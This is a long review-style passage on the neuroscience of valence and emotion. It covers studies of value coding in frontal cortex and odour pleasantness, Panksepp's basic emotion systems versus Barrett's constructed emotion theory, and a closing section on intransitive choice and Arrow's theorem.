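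Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, found some value signals specific to one sense and others shared between senses. Twenty people chose between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or a tone and a checkerboard. The chance of a reward kept changing, so they had to keep learning what each option was worth. One area of the left OFC followed the value of the tones, and another, about two centimetres away, that of the checkerboards. The vmPFC followed both. In the vmPFC, but not in the OFC, classifiers trained on tones also worked on checkerboards, and vice versa.

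Dang and colleagues argue that the brain needs both general and specific value signals. A general signal lets people compare the sound of a coffee machine with the sight of a smoothie, and specific signals let them revise the value of the smoothie without changing that of the coffee. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes a similar division for smells. OFC patterns reflect which odor a person is smelling, while the vmPFC carries a value signal that doesn't depend on the odor's identity.

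The evidence that the OFC treats tones and checkerboards separately is only moderate. Dang and colleagues hadn't planned the classifier analysis in advance. When they checked the two OFC areas using separate data, the areas differed significantly in which sense they favoured (p = 0.005), but neither area's preference was significant on its own.

The general signal in the vmPFC may not depend on comparing values. In a control task with the same tones and checkerboards, a coloured signal told people whether to repeat their last choice or switch, so they didn't need to work out values. The value signals in the OFC disappeared, but similar activity remained in the vmPFC. Dang and colleagues think the vmPFC may represent the final choice, however people made it. If so, successful cross-decoding there is weaker evidence for a single scale for choice than it seems.

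The results also conflict over the lateral OFC, where Chikazoe's group found a general code and Dang's group found specific ones. But Chikazoe's group used pictures and tastes, which are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, while Dang's group used tones and checkerboards that only signalled money. The lateral OFC could have a general code for how things feel and separate codes for what different signals predict. Testing the same people on both tasks would help settle this.

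### Signatures of feeling across the whole brain

Other researchers look for a signature of pleasant or unpleasant feeling across the whole brain. A signature is a fixed pattern of brain activity that researchers learn from one set of scans and then use to estimate how good or bad someone feels in another set. It is most useful if it works for new people, new kinds of experience and other laboratories' experiments.

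Kim, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses*, showed that patterns of brain activity can generalise to new people. Eleven people watched 32 five-second clips without speech, such as one of children laughing and running around a playground. The clips were split equally between pleasant and exciting, pleasant and calm, unpleasant and exciting, and unpleasant and calm, so valence and arousal were unrelated. The researchers could identify both from these patterns, even in people whose scans they hadn't used for training, and they corrected for features such as brightness and movement. But everyone watched the same clips, so the study doesn't show whether the patterns would also work for food or company.

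Some methods detect that people are feeling something but not whether it is good or bad. *Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals* measured activity near the surface of the brain by shining light through the scalp. The measurements distinguished emotional experiences from neutral ones well, but did poorly at distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant ones.

Lindquist and colleagues tried the hardest test, generalising across published studies. They trained a classifier on 160 results, half comparing pleasant experiences with neutral ones and half comparing unpleasant ones with neutral ones. On 40 other results, it was right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. But they had only the locations of each study's reported peaks of activity, and they expanded each peak into a 12-millimetre sphere, which removes the fine patterns that Chikazoe's and Kim's groups relied on.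 In this test, the classifier couldn't tell good feelings from bad ones using the locations of the peaks, but a signature based on finer patterns could still exist.

### Pleasant and unpleasant smells

People can easily rate smells on one scale from disgusting to delightful, but the brain might handle the two halves of the scale separately. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026) tested this in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, using unusually long recordings from an earlier study. Two women and a man had each spent about 18 hours in a scanner, smelling 160 odours over more than 4,300 trials. They rated the odours' pleasantness from −10 to 10, and found about 42% pleasant and 58% unpleasant.

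Sagar and colleagues examined the piriform cortex (a major area for smell), the amygdala, the OFC and the vmPFC. They used an odour's pleasantness rating as its valence and the rating's absolute value as its salience, so odours rated −8 and +8 are equally salient. In an initial analysis, activity in all four regions predicted both valence and salience. But activity that only distinguished good odours from bad ones, and didn't reflect how good or bad they were, could also have predicted valence in this analysis.

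So they trained one program to predict ratings of pleasant odours and another to predict ratings of unpleasant ones. Both worked in every region. Then they tested each program on the other kind of odour.

Suppose that activity in a region represents salience, so that it is 8 for odours rated −8 or +8, and 2 for odours rated −2 or +2. A program trained on the unpleasant odours learns that more activity means a less pleasant smell. Tested on the pleasant ones, it ranks the odour rated +8 below the one rated +2, so its predictions correlate negatively with the real ratings. If the region represented valence, the program would get the order right and the correlation would be positive. If pleasant and unpleasant odours had unrelated codes, the correlation would be about zero.

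The correlations between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over the three people, were:

| Region | Trained and tested on pleasant odours | Trained and tested on unpleasant odours | Trained on one kind, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piriform cortex | 0.051 | 0.158 | −0.037 |
| Amygdala | 0.059 | 0.174 | −0.025 |
| OFC | 0.190 | 0.211 | −0.068 |
| vmPFC | 0.155 | 0.162 | −0.034 |

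In the last column, only the result for the OFC is significant (p = 0.002). When Sagar and colleagues divided the ventral prefrontal cortex into six smaller areas, only area 11, towards the front of the OFC, had a significant result (r = −0.054, p = 0.012). They conclude that the piriform cortex and the amygdala encode pleasant and unpleasant odours separately, and that the OFC, especially area 11, combines these codes into one scale of salience. They were surprised to find no shared code for valence anywhere.

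Earlier studies had found a single scale for value. Sagar and colleagues cite work led by Kahnt in which activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) represented the value of signals for winning and losing money on one scale. They also cite a 2024 study of lasting pleasure and pain by Lee and colleagues as evidence that the cortex represents both valence and salience continuously. They suggest that the OFC may process smells differently from other things.

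*Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat* likewise found that amygdala patterns in 30 people changed gradually with how much they liked different foods. But this analysis compared brain activity with a model that assumed a single scale from disliked to liked. Sagar and colleagues also found a continuous valence code in the amygdala when they used methods that assumed one. The separate codes appeared only when they trained on one half of the scale and tested on the other.

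The effects are very small. A correlation of −0.068 accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in the ratings. This alone isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because even a region that coded pleasantness perfectly would give modest correlations. Single-trial fMRI signals are noisy, and the three people's ratings of the same odour were only moderately consistent between sessions, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.67.

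The sample of only three people is a bigger problem. The p-values are based on about 2,200 trials, so they suggest that the OFC result is unlikely to be chance in these three people, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in others. Eighteen hours of scanning gives a much clearer picture of each person, but three people are too few to show how much people differ.

The claim about area 11 is even weaker. Testing six areas makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.008, which area 11 doesn't reach. The evidence for separate codes in the piriform cortex also rests partly on not finding a shared one. The piriform cortex's correlation of −0.037 is closer to the OFC's −0.068 than to zero, so the two regions may not differ much. Better evidence for separate codes is that activity in the piriform cortex and the amygdala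 predicted ratings of unpleasant odours much more accurately than ratings of pleasant ones. The difference was not significant in the OFC or the vmPFC.

### One scale, two systems or a shared workspace

Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether bad feelings are simply the opposite of good ones. Lindquist and colleagues compared three answers:

- On the *bipolar* view, pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposite ends of one dimension. Some brain regions should become steadily more active, or steadily less active, as feelings go from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant.
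- On the *bivalent* view, they come from two independent systems. Some regions should respond to pleasant experiences but not unpleasant ones, and others should do the reverse.
- On the *affective workspace* view, the same regions produce both. A group of neurons may contribute to a pleasant feeling on one occasion and an unpleasant one on another.

They combined 397 brain imaging studies published between 1993 and 2011, with 6,827 participants. They left out studies of winning and losing rewards, because the motivation to get a reward differs from the pleasure of having it.

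Contrary to the bivalent view, no region responded only to pleasant experiences or only to unpleasant ones. The vmPFC and the neighbouring cingulate cortex behaved roughly as the bipolar view predicts. But many regions were more active for both pleasant and unpleasant experiences than for neutral ones, including the amygdala, the front of the insula, the ventral striatum, the thalamus and the lateral OFC. The left amygdala and part of the left insula responded more often to unpleasant experiences than to pleasant ones. Lindquist and colleagues concluded that the best fit was the workspace view, which Barrett, a co-author, had helped to propose in 2009.

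The study favored the workspace view partly because it couldn't properly test the alternatives. The bipolar view predicts that activity in some regions will fall below its neutral level, but researchers rarely report such decreases, and the database contained none. The bivalent view could be true of neurons even if it is false of regions, because a region that contains separate neurons for pleasure and displeasure will be active during both.

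Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that brain imaging also cannot show that the same neurons switch between good and bad feelings. Their best evidence for switching comes from animals. In a worm with only 302 neurons, one smell neuron can make the animal approach or avoid an odour, depending on which other chemicals are present in its nervous system. The effect of background music on the rat accumbens is another example. These examples show that switching is possible, but not that human feelings generally work this way.

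Arousal could also explain the result. A roller coaster ride and a car crash are both more arousing than a picture of a chair, so a region that responded only to arousal would be active during both pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Lindquist and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, since activity in the amygdala and the insula is stronger when people report more arousal. They also say that researchers use "arousal" to mean different things, including attention, intensity of feeling and bodily activation, and that measures of these tend to give different results.

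Experiments designed to separate the two can do so better than a review of old studies. Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, showed 26 people faces, sentences and scenes that were pleasant, unpleasant, neutral or ambiguous. One part of the amygdala followed arousal and another followed how negative the items were. Valence varied gradually along the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain. Most studies analyse only valence and arousal, or only positivity and negativity, and either analysis alone would have missed some of these results. The amygdala's response to both good and bad experiences in the 2016 review may therefore be a blend of signals from its different parts.

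### Adding up pleasure and pain

Pleasures could share a mechanism even if pleasure and pain are not on one scale. For example, the pleasures of food and friendship could depend on the same brain system while pain and disgust depend on others. So if Sagar and colleagues are right that some regions code pleasant and unpleasant smells separately, that is not evidence against a shared pleasure mechanism.

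People accept unpleasant things for the sake of pleasant ones. For example, someone may put up with a painful vaccination to go on holiday. If people make such choices on a single scale, the brain has to combine good and bad somewhere. But it could code the two feelings separately until the person has to decide, and only then convert them into one quantity. That quantity couldn't be a salience signal, because a salience signal would be the same for a delicious meal and an equally disgusting one.

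Ethical hedonists also need a way to weigh pleasure against pain. If P is the amount of pleasure in a life and N the amount of pain, they might say:

value of the life = P − k × N

Here k is the amount of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of pain. If the brain had a single signed scale on which +3 cancelled −3, a hedonist could use it to argue that k is 1. Without such a scale, hedonists would have to base k on something else, such as people's choices or moral judgement. Two hedonists could then agree about everything people feel and still disagree about whether a life was worth living, if they chose different values of k. One extra number would barely complicate hedonism, but it would become complicated if every kind of pleasure and pain needed a different k.

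People's ratings also suggest that a single signed number doesn't fully capture how good or bad something feels. Chikazoe's participants tended to give lower positive ratings to pictures they rated as more negative, but the correlation was only −0.53, whereas exact opposites would give −1. In other experiments, people have reported that a single thing made them feel good and bad at once. On a signed scale, a film that makes someone equally happy and sad would score zero, the same as a film that makes them feel neither.

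## Are emotions built in or constructed?

A film that frightens one viewer may make another angry. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so measurements of valence and arousal could be the same for both viewers. But the frightened viewer wants to get away from the film, while the angry one wants to argue with it. According to basic emotion theory, the viewers react differently because fear and anger each have their own inherited brain circuits. Constructionists think the viewers have learned to interpret much the same feeling in different ways.

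### Panksepp's seven systems

While working in a mental hospital as a student of clinical psychology, Jaak Panksepp, who later coined the term "affective neuroscience", decided that better treatments would require an understanding of emotion and that the necessary brain research could not be done on people. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes his dissertation experiments, in which he stimulated the brains of rats with electric current. Sometimes the current made a rat attack another rat in apparent rage, and sometimes it made the rat quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. The rats worked to switch off the current that caused the first kind of attack and to switch on the current that caused the second, which distinguished two states that an observer might have lumped together as aggression.

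Panksepp spent nearly five decades stimulating and damaging brains, giving drugs and measuring brain chemistry in several species. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 restatement of the theory, gives Panksepp's central claim as the existence of feelings that mammals share, that arise below the cortex and that don't derive from thought. Panksepp eventually listed seven systems, and wrote their names in capitals to keep them apart from the everyday words. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences*, a twin study, groups them as pleasant and unpleasant:

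| System | What it makes a mammal do | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, forage and pursue goals | Pleasant |
| Lust | Mate | Pleasant |
| Care | Look after its young | Pleasant |
| Play | Romp with others, mostly when young | Pleasant |
| Rage | Attack | Unpleasant |
| Fear | Freeze or flee | Unpleasant |
| Panic/grief | Cry out when separated from companions | Unpleasant |

The stimulation experiments are good evidence that small parts of the brain can set off a whole pattern of behaviour. For instance, current in certain regions makes animals produce the laughter-like calls of play. Rats probably also dislike a current they will work to stop. Working to start a current is weaker evidence of pleasure, since rats also work for stimulation that doesn't increase 'liking'. The quiet bite turned out to belong to the seeking system, which drives animals to pursue things and so seems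 closer to 'wanting'.

*Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* reports that these emotional systems look alike in anatomy, chemistry and function in every mammal studied. In *The embodied brain*, Kiverstein and Miller (2015) object to the idea of an ancient emotional brain with a newer thinking brain on top. They argue that the cortex and the structures beneath it probably evolved together. The hypothalamus exchanges signals with the cortex, for example, and parts of the amygdala are more developed in monkeys than in rats. Emotional systems could still be inherited, but human fear may differ from rat fear in more than the thoughts that accompany it.

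If Panksepp is right, human value is based on seven inherited emotional systems. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* describes these systems as supplying the emotional values that guide everyday decisions. But so few systems can lead people to value a great many things. *Toward a Machine Learning Predictive-Oriented Approach to Complement Explanatory Modeling*, which uses Panksepp's model to design a questionnaire, explains that the systems are only weakly tied to objects in the world at birth, and that personal and cultural experience forms the links. For example, two brothers might inherit much the same care system, but one might devote himself to his grandchildren and the other to racing pigeons.

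The theory also leaves open whether pleasures share a mechanism. Seeking, lust, care and play could each produce a pleasure of its own, or all four could act on the same hedonic hotspots. Basic emotion theorists also disagree about how many basic emotions there are. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* points out that their lists run from two to ten. This is a problem for the view that biology fixes the list, though the disagreement may come from limited methods, as it did when chemists disagreed about the elements before they had good ways of separating them.

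### A racing heart before a speech

Constructionists start from a different set of inherited parts. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* lists the usual ingredients of an emotion as sensations from outside the body, feelings from inside it, and concepts learned from experience and from other people. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is the most detailed version of this view. To see how it works, take a woman about to give a speech at her sister's wedding.

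Her brain first predicts what her body will need. Standing up and speaking takes energy, so her heart speeds up before she has left her chair. Barrett calls this kind of regulation *allostasis*, in which the brain prepares for the body's needs before they arise.

Her brain also predicts how these changes will feel. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* describes a model by Barrett and Simmons in which parts of the cortex that control the internal organs send their predictions both to the body and to the insula. Signals from the body arrive in the insula too. Any mismatch, or *prediction error*, travels back and corrects the next prediction. How much it corrects depends on how reliable the brain estimates the signal to be. In a simple version:

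new estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction)

The weight w ranges from 0, when the brain ignores the signal, to 1, when it relies on the signal completely. If the woman's brain predicts 100 heartbeats a minute and the signal indicates 120, a w of 0.25 gives an estimate of 105, and a w of 0.75 gives 115. What she feels therefore depends partly on her heartbeat and partly on what her brain expected.

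This produces core affect, in her case high arousal and an unpleasant tightness. Core affect becomes an emotion when her brain interprets it using similar past occasions, perhaps a school play in which her heart raced and she forgot her lines. She has learned to call such occasions fear, so she experiences fear and looks for the door. Twenty minutes later the guests are applauding and her heart is still racing, but now the occasion resembles prize-givings and passed exams, so she feels proud.

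*Emotion Beyond Bias* clarifies that, in this theory, an emotion is the state that the brain infers from prediction errors. People sometimes mistakenly summarise the theory as saying that emotions are the errors themselves.

Russell and Barrett worked on core affect together but disagree about how it becomes an emotion. Russell says people attribute the feeling to a cause, such as a speech, while Barrett says they categorise it. In her account, emotion words matter because episodes of fear have so little else in common. A child who hears adults call many different situations "scary" learns to group them.

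In the wedding example, *Feeling Like a Woman* describes a racing heart and a tense stomach as contributing to core affect that is high in arousal and negative in valence, and adds that one person may experience this as excitement and another as anxiety. But excitement is usually pleasant, so either the two people started with different core affect or the concept changed the valence. If concepts can turn an unpleasant feeling into a pleasant one, then valence is not simply something the body supplies before any learning takes effect.

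In another objection, Rolls (2025) argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that Barrett's emphasis on bodily signals conflicts with the evidence. Rolls treats emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce. On this view, the woman is afraid because the guests might laugh at her, which she would work to avoid, and her heart rate is secondary. Constructionists can reply that core affect depends on the brain's *representation* of the body, so someone whose bodily signals no longer reach the brain normally can still have core affect if past experience has left the brain with a model of the body. This answers the objection, but it also means that finding strong emotions in someone with weak bodily signals wouldn't count against the theory.

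Barrett's *Research Papers* lists two recent publications on the first and last steps. A 2025 study used a powerful 7 Tesla scanner to map the system that regulates and senses the body, in and beneath the cortex. The map shows where the system is, but researchers need other evidence to show that it works by prediction. In a 2026 article, Barrett and Miller argue that categorisation is "baked" into the brain. If so, people inherit the ability to form categories, but not necessarily the category of fear.

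### Is there a brain region for fear?

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by pooling brain scans. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (Celeghin, Diano and colleagues, 2017), which defends basic emotions, reviews the results. An early analysis of 55 studies linked fear to the amygdala and sadness to the cingulate cortex. Another, of 106 studies, also linked fear to the amygdala, as well as disgust to the insula and anger to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Vytal and Hamann later compared emotions in pairs and found a distinct pattern of activity for each emotion.

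In 2012 Barrett's group set a stricter test. A region had to be *consistent*, becoming more active whenever people felt a given emotion or saw it in others, and *specific*, doing so for that emotion alone. No region passed. Every region that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. The best-known candidates did as follows:

| Emotion | Proposed region | Result in the 2012 analysis |
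|---|---|---|
| Fear | Amygdala | More consistent when people saw fear in others, but not when they felt it; also active in disgust and other emotions |
| Disgust | Front of the insula | More consistent for disgust, but also active in anger |
| Anger | OFC | One method linked the left side to anger; another linked both sides to disgust |
| Sadness | Anterior cingulate | No preference for sadness |

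Barrett's group thinks the amygdala responds to anything new, uncertain or important, which would explain why frightening pictures activate it. In other experiments, its activity fell when people prepared to speak to an audience, a threat with nothing frightening to look at. The woman at the wedding may therefore be afraid while her amygdala is less active than usual.

Celeghin and colleagues reply that the test was unfair. Most brain regions have several functions, and what a region does at a given moment depends on which others are active with it. They call this *pluripotentiality*. Just as "fear" and "fare" are different words made of the same letters, an emotion could have its own network even if it shares every region in that network with other emotions.

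This is a good argument against requiring one brain region per emotion, but basic emotion theorists had given critics a reason to require it. Paul Ekman, one of the most influential, wrote that "there must be unique physiological patterns for each emotion" and that these patterns should not occur in other mental activity. Once both sides accept that emotions arise from overlapping networks, they disagree mainly about whether people inherit a network for fear or form it by learning.

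Pooled scans are also a poor test of Panksepp's version. Several of his systems run through the periaqueductal grey, a small column of cells in the midbrain. An ordinary scanner can hardly distinguish neighbouring circuits there, so failing to find a separate site for each emotion is weak evidence that none exists.

Celeghin and colleagues put more weight on evidence from brain damage, because it can show that an area is necessary for an emotion. People with damage to the insula and nearby structures report less disgust at things that disgust most people. One woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides reported no fear when researchers brought her close to snakes and spiders. But she later panicked when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide. So the amygdala may be necessary for fear of things a person sees or hears, but it isn't necessary for every kind of fear.

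### What a classifier's success shows

If each emotion has a pattern spread over many brain regions, a classifier might detect it even though no single region is specific to that emotion. In 2015 Tor Wager, Barrett and others tested this on 148 brain imaging studies covering 2,159 people. Their classifier predicted whether a study had examined fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy for individual emotions ranged from 43% to 86%.

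Valence and arousal could explain part of this, but not all of it. Happiness is the only pleasant emotion of the five, and sadness is usually the only unpleasant one with low arousal. A classifier that detected only valence and arousal would identify those two correctly and guess among fear, anger and disgust. It would be right about 60% of the time if each emotion had the same number of studies. However, its accuracies for the three emotions it couldn't distinguish would add up to at most 100%. In the real results, the lowest accuracy for any emotion was 43%, so any three add up to at least 129%.

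Some of what the classifier learned may have been differences between experiments. Studies of different emotions tend to use different methods. In the 2012 collection, for example, studies of seeing fear and feeling disgust often used unfamiliar pictures. A classifier can learn these differences in method as easily as it can learn differences between emotions.

Constructionists also argue more generally that a classifier's pattern is a statistical summary of many episodes and need not appear in any one of them. Suppose that every episode of anger activates only two of the regions A, B and C, and every episode of fear activates only two of D, E and F. A classifier could identify every episode correctly by counting activity in A, B and C as evidence of anger and activity in D, E and F as evidence of fear. Its pattern for anger would include A, B and C, even though no episode of anger activates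 all three.

The answer is correct but incomplete. The *Emotion* page of Barrett's Affective Science Lab lists a 2017 paper whose title denies that such patterns support basic emotions. But constructionists still have to explain why anger and fear draw on different regions in my example, and learning could be the reason. Classifiers can tell from a brain scan whether someone is looking at a shoe or a bottle, and nobody thinks people evolved a circuit for shoes. A successful classifier therefore shows that the brain distinguishes between two things, but not whether people inherited the distinction.

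Another problem is that researchers tell these classifiers in advance which emotions to look for. An *unsupervised* program sorts unlabeled scans into whatever groups fit best. If its groups matched fear, anger and sadness, it would be much harder to say that the categories came from the researchers. In 2020, Barrett's laboratory published a comparison of the two approaches, using measurements of the brain, the body and people's reported experience.

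### Heartbeats and faces

Emotions might also have signatures in the body. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, by Siegel, Sands and colleagues, including Barrett (2018), combined 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in adults and measured responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, to compare two hypotheses. If an emotion has a fingerprint, its episodes will vary a little but resemble each other enough to identify it. If an emotion is a population, in the sense that biologists treat a species as one, its episodes will vary a great deal and need not share any one bodily pattern.

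Bodies clearly reacted, with 59.4% of the measures rising on average across the emotions. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results also differed widely within each emotion. For 54% of the effects, at least 30% of the variation between results was not due to sampling error. The method of inducing the emotion, such as films or imagination, explained little of this variation.

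In *Variation is the norm*, Barrett stresses that such findings don't make emotions an illusion or bodily responses random. On this theory, the body prepares for what the person is about to do. Someone who shouts in anger needs a different supply of blood and oxygen from someone who sits in angry silence, so their hearts should behave differently.

Robert Levenson and other defenders of the fingerprint hypothesis suggest that laboratory films are too weak to produce the real pattern. This is plausible, because few people get as angry in a laboratory as they have at home. But Siegel and colleagues object that if researchers blame every failure on weak methods, no result can count against the hypothesis. The objection is fair, but the population hypothesis has a similar weakness, because noisy measurements would also produce a lot of variation and no clear fingerprints. To support Barrett's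 explanation, researchers need to show that the variation follows what people are preparing to do. An average over 202 studies can't show this, and it would be better to record the same people many times.

The most famous evidence for universal emotions comes from faces. In the classic experiments, people from many countries looked at photographs of posed expressions, chose from a short list of words, and mostly agreed. Cognitive Wonderland, a blog, explains why this agreement may be misleading. People can eliminate words they have already used, and the list may teach them the categories the experiment is meant to discover. They may also be reading only how unpleasant or intense a face is. With five faces and five words, someone who saw only valence and arousal would get about 60% right, for the same reason as the classifier. People agree much less when they have to choose their own words.

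People in different cultures may also see different emotions in the same faces. Barrett's group reported evidence of this from a remote culture in 2014, and has since studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Even within one culture, expressions may vary more than the posed photographs suggest. A 2021 study found that professional actors portraying emotions used varied expressions instead of the stereotypical ones.

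Even if people learn to read faces differently, that is only weak evidence about the emotions themselves. Someone who sees no fear in a gasping face may feel fear much as anyone else does. *The relational ground of emotion* finds more direct support for constructionism in Algerian dīwān rituals, in which music and bodily practices transform collective suffering. But a ritual could change how people feel whether or not their emotions are built in.

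### Freezing, fleeing and fear

Defenders of built-in emotions can point to animal experiments that trace circuits in far more detail than any brain scan. Researchers have mapped circuits in mammals for freezing, startling, attacking, crying out and looking after young. For instance, when a rat hears a tone that has come before a shock, it freezes, and its amygdala controls the accompanying changes in heart rate and blood pressure.

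Barrett's group accept that these circuits exist but deny that they are circuits for emotions. A threatened rat may freeze, run away, attack or push bedding towards the danger, and it uses different circuits for different actions. They ask whether the rat is unafraid when it runs away, if freezing is fear. If all the circuits are fear circuits, it isn't clear what the word "fear" adds to an account of the rat's behaviour. Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the work on the amygdala, also separates the circuits that detect and respond to threats from the conscious experience of fear, and thinks that using one word for both has caused confusion.

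This reply doesn't deal with all of Panksepp's evidence. His rats attacked when he switched on the current, but they also worked to stop it or to get more of it, so the stimulation mattered to them apart from the movement it caused. A constructionist would probably say that it changed their core affect, and that an attack together with an unpleasant, agitated feeling isn't anger without a concept of anger. That position is coherent, but it makes the disagreement about rats partly one about how to use the word "anger", since both sides then agree that a small site can produce an organised attack and a bad feeling.

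### What both theories leave built in

Constructionists deny that people inherit fear, anger and pride, but they accept an inherited core of feeling that one or two numbers can describe. *Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals* notes that their model treats the ability to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences as fundamental and universal. They are less sure that arousal is a separate dimension. Constructionists therefore don't believe that feelings are whatever a culture makes of them, though people often read them that way.

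In 2014, Barrett's laboratory reported that people who had lost much of their knowledge of what words and objects mean had trouble perceiving emotions but not affect. They could still tell that a face expressed a bad feeling, even when they could no longer tell that the feeling was anger. We should expect this result if people need concepts to distinguish anger from fear but not good from bad. However, the study was about how people perceive emotions in others, and patients who can't recognise anger may still feel it.

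The two theories divide up what is inherited and what is learned as follows:

| | Panksepp | Barrett |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited by everyone | Seven emotional systems with their own feelings | Regulating and sensing the body, valence, perhaps arousal, and an ability to form categories |
| Learned | What sets each system off | Emotion concepts, and which situations they cover |
| Different between cultures | What people fear, seek and care for | Those things, and also which emotions people have |

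The theory that emotions are built in therefore gives the more complex account of feeling. Panksepp's followers doubt that there are only two basic kinds of feeling, one good and one bad, and would expect the pleasure of play to differ in kind from the pleasure of sex. Constructionists think the two pleasures can have the same valence and arousal, and differ only because of the situation and how the person interprets it.

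Even a two-number description leaves some choice about what the numbers are. Rohr, Okon-Singer and colleagues (2013), in *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization*, used a questionnaire that measures positive and negative affect separately. Its scales lie between the axes of pleasantness and arousal. With V for pleasantness and A for arousal, a rotation of 45 degrees gives:

positive affect = (V + A) / √2

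negative affect = (A − V) / √2

An excited person with valence 1 and arousal 1 scores about 1.4 on positive affect and 0 on negative affect. An anxious person with valence −1 and arousal 1 scores 0 and about 1.4. Valence and arousal can be calculated from positive and negative affect, and vice versa, as a map can use either north and east or north-east and south-east. Questionnaires alone therefore can't show whether the brain has one scale running from bad to good or two scales that start at zero. In Rohr's 65 participants, positive and negative affect scores were unrelated. Each was associated with its own pattern of connections between brain regions, though the patterns shared some regions.

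The core may be simple to describe but complicated in the brain. Barrett and colleagues favour the affective workspace view of valence, on which the same regions produce pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so they don't expect any single site's activity to measure how good someone feels. A simple core also doesn't imply that people care only about valence. A toothache and a friend's betrayal might be equally unpleasant and equally agitating, but a person who could undo only one might still prefer to undo one rather than the other.

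### Findings that would favour each view

Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) try to reconcile the two theories in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*. They argue that basic emotion theorists mainly ask how emotions evolved, while constructionists mainly ask what causes them in the moment. In their view, the two sides broadly agree that emotions help an animal respond well to its situation, but there is limited evidence for either side's account of how emotions evolved. They propose that basic emotion theory explains the bodily states and constructionism explains the feelings that arise from them.

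Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reject the offer, calling the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" and saying that each requires different methods of evaluation. The fingerprint and population hypotheses do need different studies, since an average over many people can't reveal meaningful variation within one person. But the dispute would hardly be scientific if no result could favor one theory over the other, and the theories do make some conflicting predictions.

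An experiment could separate emotion from action by recording the same people on many occasions when they were either afraid or angry, and either kept still or fought back. If fear has an inherited network, it should look similar in the brain whether people keep still or fight back. If the body and brain mainly prepare for action, fear and anger should look alike whenever people keep still. Earlier work by Barrett's colleagues points to a mixture, because they found that brain activity during imagined fear and anger depended on both the emotion and the setting, such as whether the danger was physical or social.

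Stimulating the human brain could provide stronger evidence, because people can say what they feel. If current at one site made most people angry, whatever their language and whether they were at home or in hospital, that would strongly support basic emotion theory. Constructionism would be better supported if the same current made a person angry during an argument and excited during a game. The results so far favour constructionism, since stimulating the amygdala gives people a range of experiences besides fear. In rats, too, the surroundings can change whether a drug in the accumbens causes desire or dread. But few researchers have varied the situation while stimulating the deep sites that matter most to Panksepp's theory.

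Rats can't describe their feelings, but they could learn to press one lever after stimulation of the rage system and another after stimulation of the fear system. The experimenters would first adjust the currents until the rats worked equally hard to stop either one. They would then expose the rats to the smell of a predator, or restrain them, without any current. If the rats pressed the fear lever after the smell and the rage lever after the restraint, they would be distinguishing two equally unpleasant states, apparently without words for them, which would be hard to explain with valence and arousal alone. If they pressed the levers at random but could still tell the two currents apart, the currents would probably differ in something other than the feelings that natural threats produce.

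## What people choose and report

People, unlike rats, can say what they would choose and what they expect to enjoy. If they choose by a single quantity, their preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If that quantity is happiness, they should choose whatever they think will make them happiest.

### Three flats and no winner

Walasek and Brown allow trade-offs within a single *covering value*, such as a job candidate's worth as a teacher. If one standard deviation more extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4, a very conscientious candidate can make up for being a little shy. But the two traits would have different weights for research, and Walasek and Brown call research and teaching *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no further scale on which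 to compare them.

If comfort and location are incommensurable, it doesn't help to know that one flat is three points more comfortable and another two points better placed. The chooser can only use the order of the flats on each feature. Suppose the order is:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Comfort | B | C | A |
| Location | C | A | B |

Option A beats option B on price and location, B beats option C on price and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and location. Someone who picks whichever option is better on most features will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with features in place of voters.

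In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever rule gets round the problem. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining several rankings into one consistent overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every ranking puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the separate rankings order X and Y.
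- No single ranking always decides the result.

For example, always taking the cheapest flat is consistent but breaks the last condition. Ranking the flats on each feature and choosing the one with the lowest total breaks the third. Walasek and Brown give a case with seven features in which three flats have totals of 13, 14 and 15, so the first flat wins. If the second flat is let to someone else, the totals for the first and third become 11 and 10, so the third now beats the first, although neither flat has changed.

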